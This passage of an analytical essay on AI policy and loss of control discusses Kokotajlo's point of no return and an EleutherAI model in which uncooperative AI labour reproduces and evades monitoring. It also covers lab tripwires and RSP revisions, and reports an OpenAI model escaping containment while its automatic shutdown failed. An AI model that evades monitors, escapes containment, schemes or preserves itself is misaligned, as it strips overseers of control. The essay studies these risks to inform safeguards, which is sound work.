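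A defender of punctuated equilibrium could say that the Accord was a minor change and that pressure for a larger one is still building. That may be true, but the same explanation would fit whatever happens next. Watching for moderate changes would be a fairer test, because they should be rare if the theory is right. If the United States reached strict regulation through a dozen medium-sized steps over five years, incrementalism would have been the better guide.

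### Europe's slower machinery

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and it took much longer. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its requirements apply in stages, starting with bans on certain uses in February 2025 and duties for makers of general-purpose models in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on those makers, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater (ComplianceHub.Wiki, 2026).

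The Act partly fits both theories. The Commission's proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made them a central subject of the negotiations. The phased dates are closer to Lindblom's method, since they let officials adjust the later duties before those duties apply.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026) reports that an amendment to the EU's AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The delay took effect six days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It wasn't a response to the breach, because the Commission had proposed it the previous November, but it shows how little a slow legal process may react to the news. The slow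 process also protects the rest of the Act, because no single official can repeal it by signing an order. The Commission's power to fine model makers began on schedule in August 2026.

### Whether the burst will last

The 1950 pension reform lasted. Social Security spending had risen 71% by 1952, and it kept growing by at least 10% a year for the next three years. Congress had put the change into law, and millions of people would have lost money if a later Congress had reversed it.

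President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, then brought back a weaker, voluntary version in his own order 17 months later. Presidents can issue executive orders without Congress and revoke their predecessors' orders just as easily. The kurtosis figures are consistent with this, because executive orders change about as unevenly as news coverage does. However, those figures measure how many orders presidents issue, not how much each order changes.

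The Accord has even less backing than an order. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force commissioned a report on AI risk at its first official meeting but did not discuss new laws or rules. Its leaders had warned companies that failure to take responsibility for incidents "will not be tolerated", but the warning will have little effect next year unless someone is still willing to act on it. The safety teams and auditors could still help the Accord last. A firm that earns its living by auditing frontier labs has a reason to lobby for compulsory audits. But it would also depend on the labs for its fees, so it might not want the audits to be very strict.

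### Counting on a government to act

A government may be likely to act eventually but unlikely to act in time. If there is an independent 10% chance of a major change in AI policy each year, the chance of at least one over ten years is about 65%, but the chance within a given two-year window is only 19%.

An agreement between two governments is harder still. *AI 2040: Plan A* requires Washington and Beijing to be ready at the same time. If each independently had a 20% chance of being ready in a given year, both would be ready in only 4% of years. A shock that frightened both would improve those odds a lot. The Hugging Face breach doesn't seem to have been such a shock, since Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, found that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. That month, China launched its own AI governance organization with 28 other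 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

The events of 2026 suggest that a government acting suddenly uses the tools it already has. The government could restrict models within weeks because it had export controls, but it had no tested way to verify a slowdown, which is why the petition asked for one. Anyone relying on a critical moment should therefore probably put most of their effort into the years before it, when people can draft the law, test the inspections and give some agency the power to use them. Much of this preparation could happen through Lindblom's small steps. If a burst of policymaking then came, governments would have something better to adopt than another set of voluntary promises.

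Governments that respond mainly to shocks are also more likely to act on the kind of loss of control the decision view describes than on gradual loss, even if gradual loss turns out to be more common. The intrusion at Hugging Face was easy to report and hard to ignore because it had a specific victim and date. If a hundred hospitals slowly lost the ability to work without AI, there might be no such event to draw a president's attention until one of them failed.

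## Where the point of no return would fall

A government or lab that will probably act within ten years may still act too late to keep control of AI. In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo placed "too late" at the point of no return, when the people working on the problem "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". People planning their careers often ask how long they have until AI takes over, but he thought they should plan around the point of no return instead.

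Kokotajlo puts the point of no return before any visible takeover because resistance can become hopeless while humans are still in charge. He gives three examples. In the first, a lab has safely contained a superhuman AI, but nobody knows how to align it, and other developers will release their own before anyone can dissuade them. In the second, weaker systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that nobody can win the political argument for slowing down AI. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so partisan that companies and governments won't take the risk seriously. The first example fits the decision view and the second fits the drift view, so the idea favours neither. Kokotajlo also allows that people's influence might fade over several years, and that this might already have begun.

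### Stopping distance

A commenter objected that a point of no return exists only relative to what people could do about the problem, unlike a takeover, which would be an event in the world.

For example, a car heading towards a wall at speed *v*, with brakes that slow it at a rate *a*, needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 20 metres per second, the point of no return is 25 metres from the wall if the brakes slow the car at 8 m/s², and 50 metres if they slow it at 4 m/s². Nobody could find that point by studying the road alone. If the driver takes a second to react, the distances become 45 and 70 metres.

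Kokotajlo agreed and answered that he had defined the point relative to a "we", a group whose present influence could shrink drastically. He measures the loss from the group's current influence, so a group that was stronger five years ago reaches its point of no return only when it loses most of the influence it still has. The commenter still doubted that influence would run out at any identifiable moment. On the commenter's view, a pessimist about alignment should think that most of the chance has already been lost, some of it when OpenAI was launched and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

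The commenter is right that the date is partly conventional. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of preventing the loss, and the chance shrinks by a tenth each year. It drops below 10% in year 16 and below 5% in year 22, and nothing special happens in either year. But a plan that takes twenty years to work is worse than one that takes five, whichever threshold we choose. The point of no return is still a useful idea if we define it as the last time at which a given group, with given means, could still prevent the loss.

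Climate scientists have calculated such dates. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) estimated the latest year in which governments could start acting and still have a 67% chance of keeping warming below 2°C in 2100. That year was 2035 if the share of renewable energy then rose by 2 percentage points a year, and 2045 if it rose by 5 points a year. Removing a lot of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century moved the 2035 date to 2042. If people would accept only a 5% risk of missing the target, the date was 2022. All four cases assume the same climate and differ only in the means used and the risk accepted.

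### Whether there is still time

A group can act in time only if it has at least as much time left as it needs to detect the problem, decide what to do and withdraw. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a hospital network will lose control of its AI systems in 24 months if nothing changes. After *t* months, it has 24 − *t* months left. Withdrawing would take 6 months at the start, but every month of delegation adds half a month, because there are more tasks to take back and fewer people who remember how to do them. The time needed is therefore 6 + 0.5*t* months.

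| Month | Months left | Months needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| 6 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 18 | 6 | 15 | −9 |

The network has to start by month 12, a year before the loss and probably while the systems are working well. If the time needed had stayed at 6 months, it could have started as late as month 18.

In general, if the loss comes at month *D*, and the time needed starts at *N* months and grows by *g* months each month, the last possible start is month (*D* − *N*)/(1 + *g*). If the network detected problems a month sooner, the last possible start would be only two-thirds of a month later. Halving the rate at which withdrawal gets harder would move it from month 12 to about month 14.

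Nobody would know in advance that the loss would come in month 24. If it were equally likely to come in month 18 or month 30, the average would still be 24, but the latest month to start would be month 8 in the first case and month 16 in the second. A network that planned for the average and started in month 12 would have an even chance of being too late. The same effect moved the climate date from 2035 to 2022.

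Deciding can take up most of the time needed to act. The European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. In *AI 2027*, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of keeping control, assuming someone can shut the AI down almost immediately. A government that needed six months would have had to start in June, before the story's worrying evidence about Agent-4 existed.

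### Too little knowledge, then too little control

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in general terms in 1980. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, as quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). Once the need is obvious, change has become slow, difficult and expensive. In 1908, for example, manufacturers could easily have changed the design of cars, but nobody could predict what millions of them would do to the air. By the time people knew, companies, workers and drivers all had reasons to resist a change.

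People can sometimes control a new technology, although the dilemma, taken literally, implies that they never can. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, they have often succeeded when the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar. Engineers can measure a new engine's exhaust, for example, without understanding everything about the engine. Nuclear power, which Collingridge thought was the clearest case of his dilemma, has had a much better safety record than people feared in the 1970s. There are few reactors, competent organizations run them, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. Control has been harder where the cause of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the technology is diffuse and hard to define.

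Training a frontier model is a little like running a reactor, since only a few companies do it and inspectors would know where to go. But AI use in thousands of hospitals, offices and ministries has all three features that make control hard. So the dilemma is probably worse for a gradual loss of control across society than for a sudden one that starts inside a lab.

Regulators have also usually caught up after the damage began. Countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up later. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this as a success only where nature does not collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime.

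### When the way back is longer

Some systems show hysteresis, meaning their state depends on their history as well as on present conditions. Undoing a change in such a system can be much harder than preventing it would have been.

Shallow lakes are the standard example. Phosphorus from farms and sewage feeds algae, which can turn a clear lake murky. Kuiper, van Altena and colleagues (2015), in *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes*, simulated a typical lake and found that it turned murky when 3.7 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre flowed in each day. It cleared again only when the flow fell to 1.3 milligrams, about a third of that level. The amount of algae, which lake managers usually measure, hardly changed before the shift, but a measure of the food web's stability worsened.

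Real lakes may not behave like this. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, examined 902 lakes in Denmark and the United States and found no sign of two separate stable states. When they averaged the data over five years, they found a smooth relationship between nutrient levels and algae, with nutrients explaining more than 80% of the variation. If hysteresis is doubtful in its best-known example, we should have evidence before assuming it for hospitals or governments.

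So far, the case for hysteresis in people's reliance on AI is mostly theoretical. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models people who gain skill from tasks they do themselves and lose it when they delegate. If the share of tasks they delegate never changes, their skill settles at the same level wherever it started. But if they delegate more whenever AI does better than they do, they eventually either regain full skill and stop delegating, or lose their skill and delegate everything.

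A small difference in how much someone delegates at the start can decide between these endings. On the default settings of Huang and Vishnoi's model, if a person and an AI are equally good at a task and both halfway up the skill scale, the dividing line is at one-third of tasks delegated. Someone who delegates 30% will end up fully skilled, while someone who delegates 36% will eventually lose the skill. The line is lower for people with less skill, so once the second person has lost enough, going back to 30% won't reverse the loss.

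The line also moves down as AI improves, so a person could cross it without doing anything differently, just because a better model came out. The drift view depends on something like this unusual kind of point of no return, which people can cross without making a bad choice at the time.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a bleaker model. Once human ability has fallen to zero, it takes about 2,000 units of the model's time to return to 0.5 on its scale, even with all AI removed. With full delegation, ability never recovers. This result depends heavily on assuming that people with no ability relearn extremely slowly. A real hospital could restore skills faster by hiring staff from elsewhere or buying a textbook. Huang and Vishnoi likewise describe their model as a guide to possible patterns, and the people in it respond only to how well a task goes. In practice, an employer who makes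 staff practise for safety reasons could keep them above the threshold.

### A model of AI that builds AI

In August 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a mathematical model of whether people can keep AI under control while it does more and more of the work of building its successors. The model divides this work into human labour, which stays fixed, and AI labour, which grows. AI labour is uncooperative if a much better future audit would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to pass the same behaviour on to later systems; otherwise it is cooperative. The classification applies to tasks, so one AI model can do both kinds.

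Four processes change the balance:

- **Leakage:** people and cooperative AI accidentally produce some uncooperative AI, for instance through a badly designed training task.
- **Reproduction:** each kind of AI labour helps to produce more of its own kind.
- **Detection and repair:** people and cooperative AI find misbehaviour, document it and fix it.
- **Evasion:** uncooperative AI develops ways to hide, and systems also get harder to monitor simply because they get bigger and stranger.

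The central equation describes *u*, the uncooperative share of AI labour:

*u*′ = γ(*n* − *u*)

Here *n* is the uncooperative share of newly produced AI labour, and *u*′ is the rate at which *u* changes as AI labour grows. The share rises when new labour is worse than existing labour and falls when it is better. γ, which EleutherAI sets at 1.75, controls how quickly new systems replace old ones. In turn,

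*n* = (1 − *f*)(*L* + *ku*)/*F*

where *f* is the fraction of misbehaviour that people have found and fixed, *L* is leakage, *k* is how well uncooperative AI reproduces compared with cooperative AI, and *F* is all new production. On the central settings *k* is 1, so neither kind has an advantage, and about 6% of the work of people and cooperative AI leaks.

Putting the central values into these equations shows why the share starts to climb:

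| | Today | Same share, once human labour is negligible | Where the share settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share of AI labour (*u*) | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Misbehaviour found and fixed (*f*) | 28% | 28% | 19% |
| Uncooperative share of new AI labour (*n*) | 5% | 8% | 25% |
| Part of new uncooperative labour that comes from reproduction | 12% | 46% | 84% |

In the model, human labour today outweighs AI labour five to one, so nearly all new misbehaviour comes from leakage, and repairs are enough to hold the uncooperative share steady. As AI labour grows, human work matters less and uncooperative AI contributes more to its own future. The share then rises, leaving more AI labour working on evasion and less on monitoring. This lowers *f* and raises the share further, until it settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it admits this threshold is somewhat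 arbitrary.

The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, so a fast and a slow takeoff follow the same path at different speeds. To convert this into calendar time, EleutherAI assumes that AI labour doubles every five months, so it would match human labour in about a year. On the central path, the uncooperative share crosses 10% about 1.4 years after that and takes more than five years to pass 20%.

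EleutherAI also ran the model hundreds of times with different plausible settings. The share stayed below 10% in 35% of runs. Among runs that ended above 20%, the times at which they first crossed that level varied enormously:

| Runs that end above 20% | When they cross 20%, relative to AI labour matching human labour |
|---|---|
| Fastest tenth | At about the same time |
| Fastest quarter | Within about five months |
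| Median | About 1.4 years later |
| Slowest quarter | More than three years later |

So a gradual failure can still happen quickly. In the fastest quarter of these runs, the share passes 20% within about 17 months of the start. A regulator that took as long as the European Union did to write the AI Act would still be drafting its rules at that point.

The runs also quantify Collingridge's dilemma. If observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI labour matches human labour, the chance of a good outcome rises from 35% to 60%. If it is no higher than today's when AI labour is five times human labour, the chance rises to 79%. Waiting for the later measurement gives much better information, but by then the fastest quarter of the failing runs have already crossed 20%. Even a clean record can't guarantee a good outcome, because for every good run there was a bad one whose observed misbehaviour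 stayed within two percentage points of the good run's.

### How much of the smoothness is built in

The handover is a long process that people have to keep managing. EleutherAI found no single handoff that decides whether people keep control, and nothing special happens in the model when AI labour overtakes human labour. On the central path there is no point of no return in the usual sense, because changing the starting share makes no lasting difference. Permanently raising monitoring to about three times its present level would bring the share below 10%.

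The smoothness is partly built into the model, so this is weaker evidence for the drift view than it looks. The rates of leakage, reproduction and repair stay constant throughout each run, so little could cause a jump. EleutherAI acknowledges that a sudden rise in leakage would produce an abrupt failure. The model also holds policy fixed, with no votes, pauses or new laws, so it can't show that a vote wouldn't matter.

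EleutherAI tried to reproduce *AI 2027* by raising leakage to 90% when Agent-4 arrives. Uncooperative AI then takes over almost completely by the time AI labour is a hundred times human labour. Before that, observed misbehaviour rises sharply, because the new systems need time to work out how to hide it. At that level of leakage, monitoring and the speed of repairs must both increase 30-fold to hold the uncooperative share to just over 10%. If one new model could change leakage that much, the decision to build it would matter far more than the many small steps before it.

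The central figure of 25% also depends on uncertain assumptions. EleutherAI starts from evidence that monitors catch AI systems misbehaving in roughly 1–5% of cases, and assumes that monitors catch half of all misbehaviour, though the true fraction could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. It also assumes that all of today's misbehaviour can reproduce itself, although very little of it can. If only a tenth could, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a simplified account of the model, says the most important thing to understand is the effect of misbehaviour that no longer needs human help.

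Errors also run in the other direction. When EleutherAI let the rates of leakage and reproduction fluctuate strongly, the proportion of good runs fell from 35% to as low as 20%. A brief period in which uncooperative AI spreads easily can do permanent damage, but lasting safety doesn't follow from a brief good period. This result is close to the erosion-and-trigger view, though the model is too simple to show what the final loss would look like.

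### Final for whom

Writers have suggested several events as the point of no return. They are easier to compare if we ask who could still act after each one.

| Candidate | For whom it is final | Who might still act |
|---|---|---|
| A vote to continue | Staff whose only means was to persuade the committee | The committee, its government |
| Loss of the ability to check AI's work | Safety teams and auditors who must find a fault before they can correct it | Anyone who can shut the whole system down |
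| Dependence that makes withdrawal ruinous | A company or hospital that wouldn't survive it | A state that can bear or share the cost |
| Loss of the political means to act | Citizens, and officials whose orders nobody carries out | Whoever still controls the AI, if anyone does |

Of the possible points of no return, a vote has the clearest date but is the least final. After the October vote in *AI 2027*, the worried researchers have lost their chance to change course, but the committee and the President still have theirs. A vote is final for everyone only if it starts something that can't be stopped, such as releasing a model's weights to the public, because nobody can then recall every copy.

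**Losing the ability to check AI's work** is more serious, because any response depends on detecting the problem first. A government could still cut the power to a data centre without knowing what was wrong with the model inside, but it would need a reason to, and the evidence would come from people who could no longer tell a good model from a bad one. This loss may also be reversible, since a safety team could regain the ability if researchers later find a better way to examine AI systems.

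**Ruinous dependence** works differently, since people may know exactly what is wrong and still be able to turn the system off. If the imaginary electricity grid needed two years of rolling blackouts while it trained new controllers, its owner would go bankrupt long before they finished. A government could cover the losses and ration power, as in wartime, so it would reach the point of no return later. How much later depends on what else relies on the grid and on how bad the alternative looks. People who believed that the AI was about to kill them would accept hardship that they would reject for a small improvement in safety. Dependence alone is therefore rarely final in the strict sense, but it can easily delay a withdrawal until something else makes it impossible.

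**Losing the political means to act** is probably the most final loss for most people. If an automated state no longer needs taxpayers or soldiers, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, citizens can't use their votes or work to demand that anyone restore the other safeguards. The loss wouldn't be final for a few owners whose AI systems still obeyed them. Kokotajlo's example of ruined public debate is a milder case, because political will can come back after a scandal or a disaster. A government that is unwilling to act one year has passed its point of no return only if it would fail even after becoming willing.

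Different groups may lose their last chance to prevent a loss of control at different times, and in any order. Suppose a lab's safety team loses its last chance in month 8, its directors in month 12 and the government in month 18. The point of no return for humanity is then month 18, since someone could still prevent the loss until then. But the government's extra six months help only if it knows there is a problem. During that time, the people who understand the model best can only try to convince officials, who may be waiting for the lab to act.

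## Which safety measures suit sudden loss and which suit gradual loss

In a sudden loss of control, people might have only minutes to respond, so they need to make most decisions beforehand. In a gradual loss, they might have years, but no particular day when they must act. Few safeguards work well in both situations, and some that protect against a sudden loss could make a gradual one more likely.

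### Tripwires and the power to halt

A tripwire is a condition set in advance that, once met, requires a stated response. An if-then commitment is a company's promise to make such a response. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a British government guide, recommends that labs name their risk thresholds, commit to particular protections at each one, and be ready to pause if those protections aren't in place.

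Committing early helps because people choose the threshold before they know which model will cross it or how close a rival will be. The imaginary lab with a launch on 1 October found that its model hid mistakes in 3% of long tasks. If the lab had decided in January not to release any model that did this in more than 2% of them, its managers would have had much less to argue about in September.

A tripwire also needs a response that works. In September 2026 a model got out of a restricted training environment at OpenAI. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, so the model kept working until somebody ended the run manually, two and a half hours later. If the model had worked at 50 times human speed,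 like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, each copy would have done about three weeks' work in that time. By November OpenAI could stop its research models' output within 35 seconds, but only after a person gave the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, unlike the night before the *Challenger* launch, when the engineers who wanted to stop had to prove their case. The monitoring uses a lot of computing power, roughly 20% as much as the work being monitored, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

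The person on duty also needs the authority to halt a run. Suppose a false alarm wastes $2 million of computing time and a real failure would cost $2 billion. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real failure is above 0.1%. An engineer who expects to be blamed for false alarms will wait until a failure seems much more likely than that.

An emergency response plan sets out in advance who can give the order, whom they must tell and how other systems will cope. Stix and colleagues want such plans to be wide-reaching and easy to carry out. OpenAI has a standard plan for sorting, investigating and reporting incidents raised by staff, users or automated monitors, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

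### What the labs promised

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale up outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. The company also wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The next major version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), kept the promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

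Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In version 3.4, from July of that year, the company promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. This roughly means that the models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI-driven research has doubled the pace of progress.

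- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

In a close race against one careless rival, neither promise applies. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

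OpenAI at first said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The old and new levels aren't fully comparable, because the original scale rated the risk left after safeguards and the new one rates a model's abilities. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also committed to halting further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards.

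OpenAI reached that level in 2026. On 7 August it determined that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability. It kept many of Astra's workloads paused while it moved them to more secure systems, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed the rating, and the company released the model that month with stronger safeguards. So the tripwire changed what OpenAI did, but it led to a delay and extra protection rather than a cancelled model.

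Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Stix and colleagues note that by 2025 the company had committed to assessing abilities that could help an AI system "undermine human control". An assessment works as a tripwire only if the company also states what it will do about a bad result.

### Learning or loosening

Labs should change their rules as they learn more, and a threshold written in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong ability. But a company can also describe a weaker promise as a lesson. Anthropic's changes include some of each:

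| Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: six months between full evaluations instead of three | Teams were rushing their tests | Fewer but perhaps better checks |
| October 2024: an ability to replicate itself leads to more tests, not automatically to stronger safeguards | The original level no longer seemed dangerous enough | A weaker tripwire |
| May 2025: the security standard excludes sophisticated insiders | Theft by the few capable employees hardly changes the main risks | A standard that is easier to meet |
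| February 2026: the promise to pause depends on competitors | Stopping alone could leave the least careful companies in front | Fewer cases where it must stop |
| February 2026: public Risk Reports every three to six months | More accountability | A risk that is harder to hide |

The timing of some changes is uncomfortable. Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations after finishing one round three days late. It excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard eight days before announcing that it was putting the standard into force. On 10 February 2026 it wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult", and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. Each explanation is reasonable on its own, as were NASA's explanations for the damaged O-rings before the Challenger disaster.

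Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as the product of more than two years' experience. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Those are reasons stopping alone would harm the company or be useless, but they aren't evidence that the models are safer. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. A participant in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that Anthropic could have made the promise conditional from the start if that was what it meant.

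Anthropic's best defence is that a promise to stop even if its competitors don't might do harm by letting less careful companies set the pace of development. It has published every revision with a list of changes, and it has given the trust that elects most of its board the power to demand outside review. The changes to its testing methods seem mostly to reflect what it learned, but it also loosened its promise to stop, even if it was justified in doing so. That may matter beyond the company, because frameworks like this have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

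Anthropic's voluntary delay in November went further than its policy required. This reflects well on its leaders in 2026, but it means that a stop depends on their judgement under pressure, and a tripwire is supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

OpenAI has been rewriting its framework too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the critical thresholds dated from 2023 and that models were approaching or reaching them. When models approach or reach a threshold, a company knows most about whether it makes sense, but also has the strongest reason to move it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, proposed a stricter rule that would require labs to document their case for safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

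### An alarm that never goes off

A threshold can also move without anyone rewriting a policy. Suppose a hospital lets AI make 10% of its routine decisions alone, and that share grows by 4 percentage points every three months. The hospital sets an alarm for a rise of more than 10 points. The alarm could measure the rise since the last quarterly review or since the start.

| Review | Share AI decides alone | Rise since last review | Alarm that resets | Rise since the start | Fixed alarm |
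|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 4 | Silent | 4 | Silent |
| 2 | 18% | 4 | Silent | 8 | Silent |
| 3 | 22% | 4 | Silent | 12 | Goes off |
| 10 | 50% | 4 | Silent | 40 | Still on |
| 20 | 90% | 4 | Silent | 80 | Still on |

If the share rises by *r* points between reviews and the limit is *T*, the resetting alarm goes off only when *r* is greater than *T*. The fixed alarm goes off at the first review *n* where *n* × *r* is greater than *T*. More frequent reviews make the resetting alarm less likely to go off, because the share changes less between reviews. A hospital that checked every month would see the share rise by little more than 1 point each time.

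The fixed alarm has a weakness too, because managers can respond to it by raising the limit. They may be right to do so if the AI has become much more accurate, but they should have to show evidence of that and keep the original 10% on the chart so that later managers can see how far the limit has moved.

Neither alarm would help much in a sudden failure. If the AI's share jumped from 14% to 60% the day after a review, nobody would find out for three months.

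Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has a fixed baseline of this kind. It compares the current pace of progress with the fastest sustained pace the company saw before AI contributed much to the research. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. A lab could therefore hand most of its research to AI without crossing the threshold, as long as the overall pace stayed constant. Anthropic would still count the threshold as crossed once AI could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost, but by then the gradual change would be complete.

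OpenAI has proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The limits are meant to change as confidence in safety improves and people become more capable. If they could also tighten when people lost skills, they would respond to some kinds of gradual loss. OpenAI hasn't set the exact threshold, and someone would have to measure human abilities as carefully as AI abilities.

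### Making people decide again

Safeguards against gradual loss have to prompt people to make decisions that wouldn't otherwise come up. Stix and colleagues recommend checking where people will use each AI system and what it can affect, and giving it only the permissions its task needs. This catches plainly excessive permissions, but a hospital could grant a hundred permissions that each pass the check and still become unable to manage without AI.

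A limit on total delegation guards against gradual loss of control. If a hospital has 50 essential tasks and lets AI handle at most 20 of them alone, it must take one back before handing over a 21st. Managers have to compare tasks with one another, instead of asking each time whether delegating one more would do harm. A plain count treats printing menus and choosing drug doses alike, so it would be better to limit the number of delegated tasks that staff couldn't take over within a day.

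An AI with an expiring approval loses the task unless someone renews it, instead of keeping it until someone intervenes. If a hospital has 200 approvals that each last a year, and a proper review takes three hours, the reviews take 600 hours a year, about a third of a full-time job. Reviewers may renew everything out of habit, or because the hospital can't let an approval lapse when nobody remembers how to do the work. For important tasks, renewal should therefore depend on a recent drill in which staff did the work without the AI.

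A hospital that holds four such drills a year works without AI on about 1% of days. Keeping enough people skilled requires more work without AI, because they need practice between drills. For example, doctors could do one colonoscopy in ten without it. In the Polish study, after the centres introduced AI, the detection rate was about 3 percentage points lower in procedures without it than in procedures with it. If that gap reflects the help AI gives, doctors practising this way would miss an adenoma in about 3 more patients in every 1,000. But the doctors' detection rate before AI was introduced was higher than their later rate with it, so if practice kept their skills at that earlier level, it might not cause any additional misses.

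The hospital should also track people's influence over time. It could record how many staff can run each service by hand, how long they take to restore it after an outage, and how many planted errors they catch in the AI's advice.

None of these measures is fast enough for a sudden failure. A hospital with yearly approvals is, on average, six months from its next review when a fault appears. Even Anthropic's rule for internal models that pose significantly greater risks allows 30 days to publish an analysis, but the OpenAI run in September ended within three hours.

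### Indications and warning

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose borrowing a method from intelligence agencies, which use it to detect threats before they arrive. Analysts first list indicators, the kinds of behaviour that would suggest that people are losing control. They then look for indications, which are documented cases of that behaviour. The seven indicators are:

- scheming
- manipulation
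- deception
- self-preservation
- taking resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong elsewhere
- drifting away from safe behaviour over time

The evidence then determines a warning level, which tells an organization how strong its safeguards should be:

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no indicators |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
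| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down, correction doesn't work and there is harm on a large scale |

This method suits a loss that builds up through a series of incidents. Unlike a single tripwire, it can combine weak signs, and it gives technical staff and executives a shared scale for agreeing on responses before a crisis. It is harder to apply to incidents that fit more than one category. The Hugging Face break-in began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but it harmed another company's real systems.

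The larger gap is that all seven indicators describe only the AI's behaviour and leave out the people. The imaginary electricity grid would stay at Level 0 for twelve years while its controllers retired, because its AI behaves well. An eighth indicator that measures lost human skill from a fixed starting point would close much of this gap.

### Building the option to slow down

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argued in 2026 that the government should build the ability to slow automated AI research before deciding whether to use it. People disagree about how much automation will speed up progress and how dangerous that would be. They may still be able to agree on what to do if AI passes a particular threshold, since those who think AI will never pass it have little to lose by agreeing.

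In IFP's version, officials would identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If AI crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move staff and computing power to safer uses, including safety research, work to make society more resilient, and wider use of existing AI.

IFP's 23 proposals would help prepare for this. They include better public information about automated research, equipment for verifying what AI chips are doing, and a data centre that inspectors could fully check. IFP also wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models. That budget would pay for itself if it had a 1% chance each year of preventing $8.4 billion in harm. IFP also argues that without a prepared option, a frightened government might do something cruder, such as banning new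 data centres.

However, policymakers can lose an option by waiting too long. IFP asks how long they would have to choose a response if progress stayed exponential, but doesn't answer. It also doesn't settle which activities the thresholds should cover, and the camps would probably start to disagree again over that.

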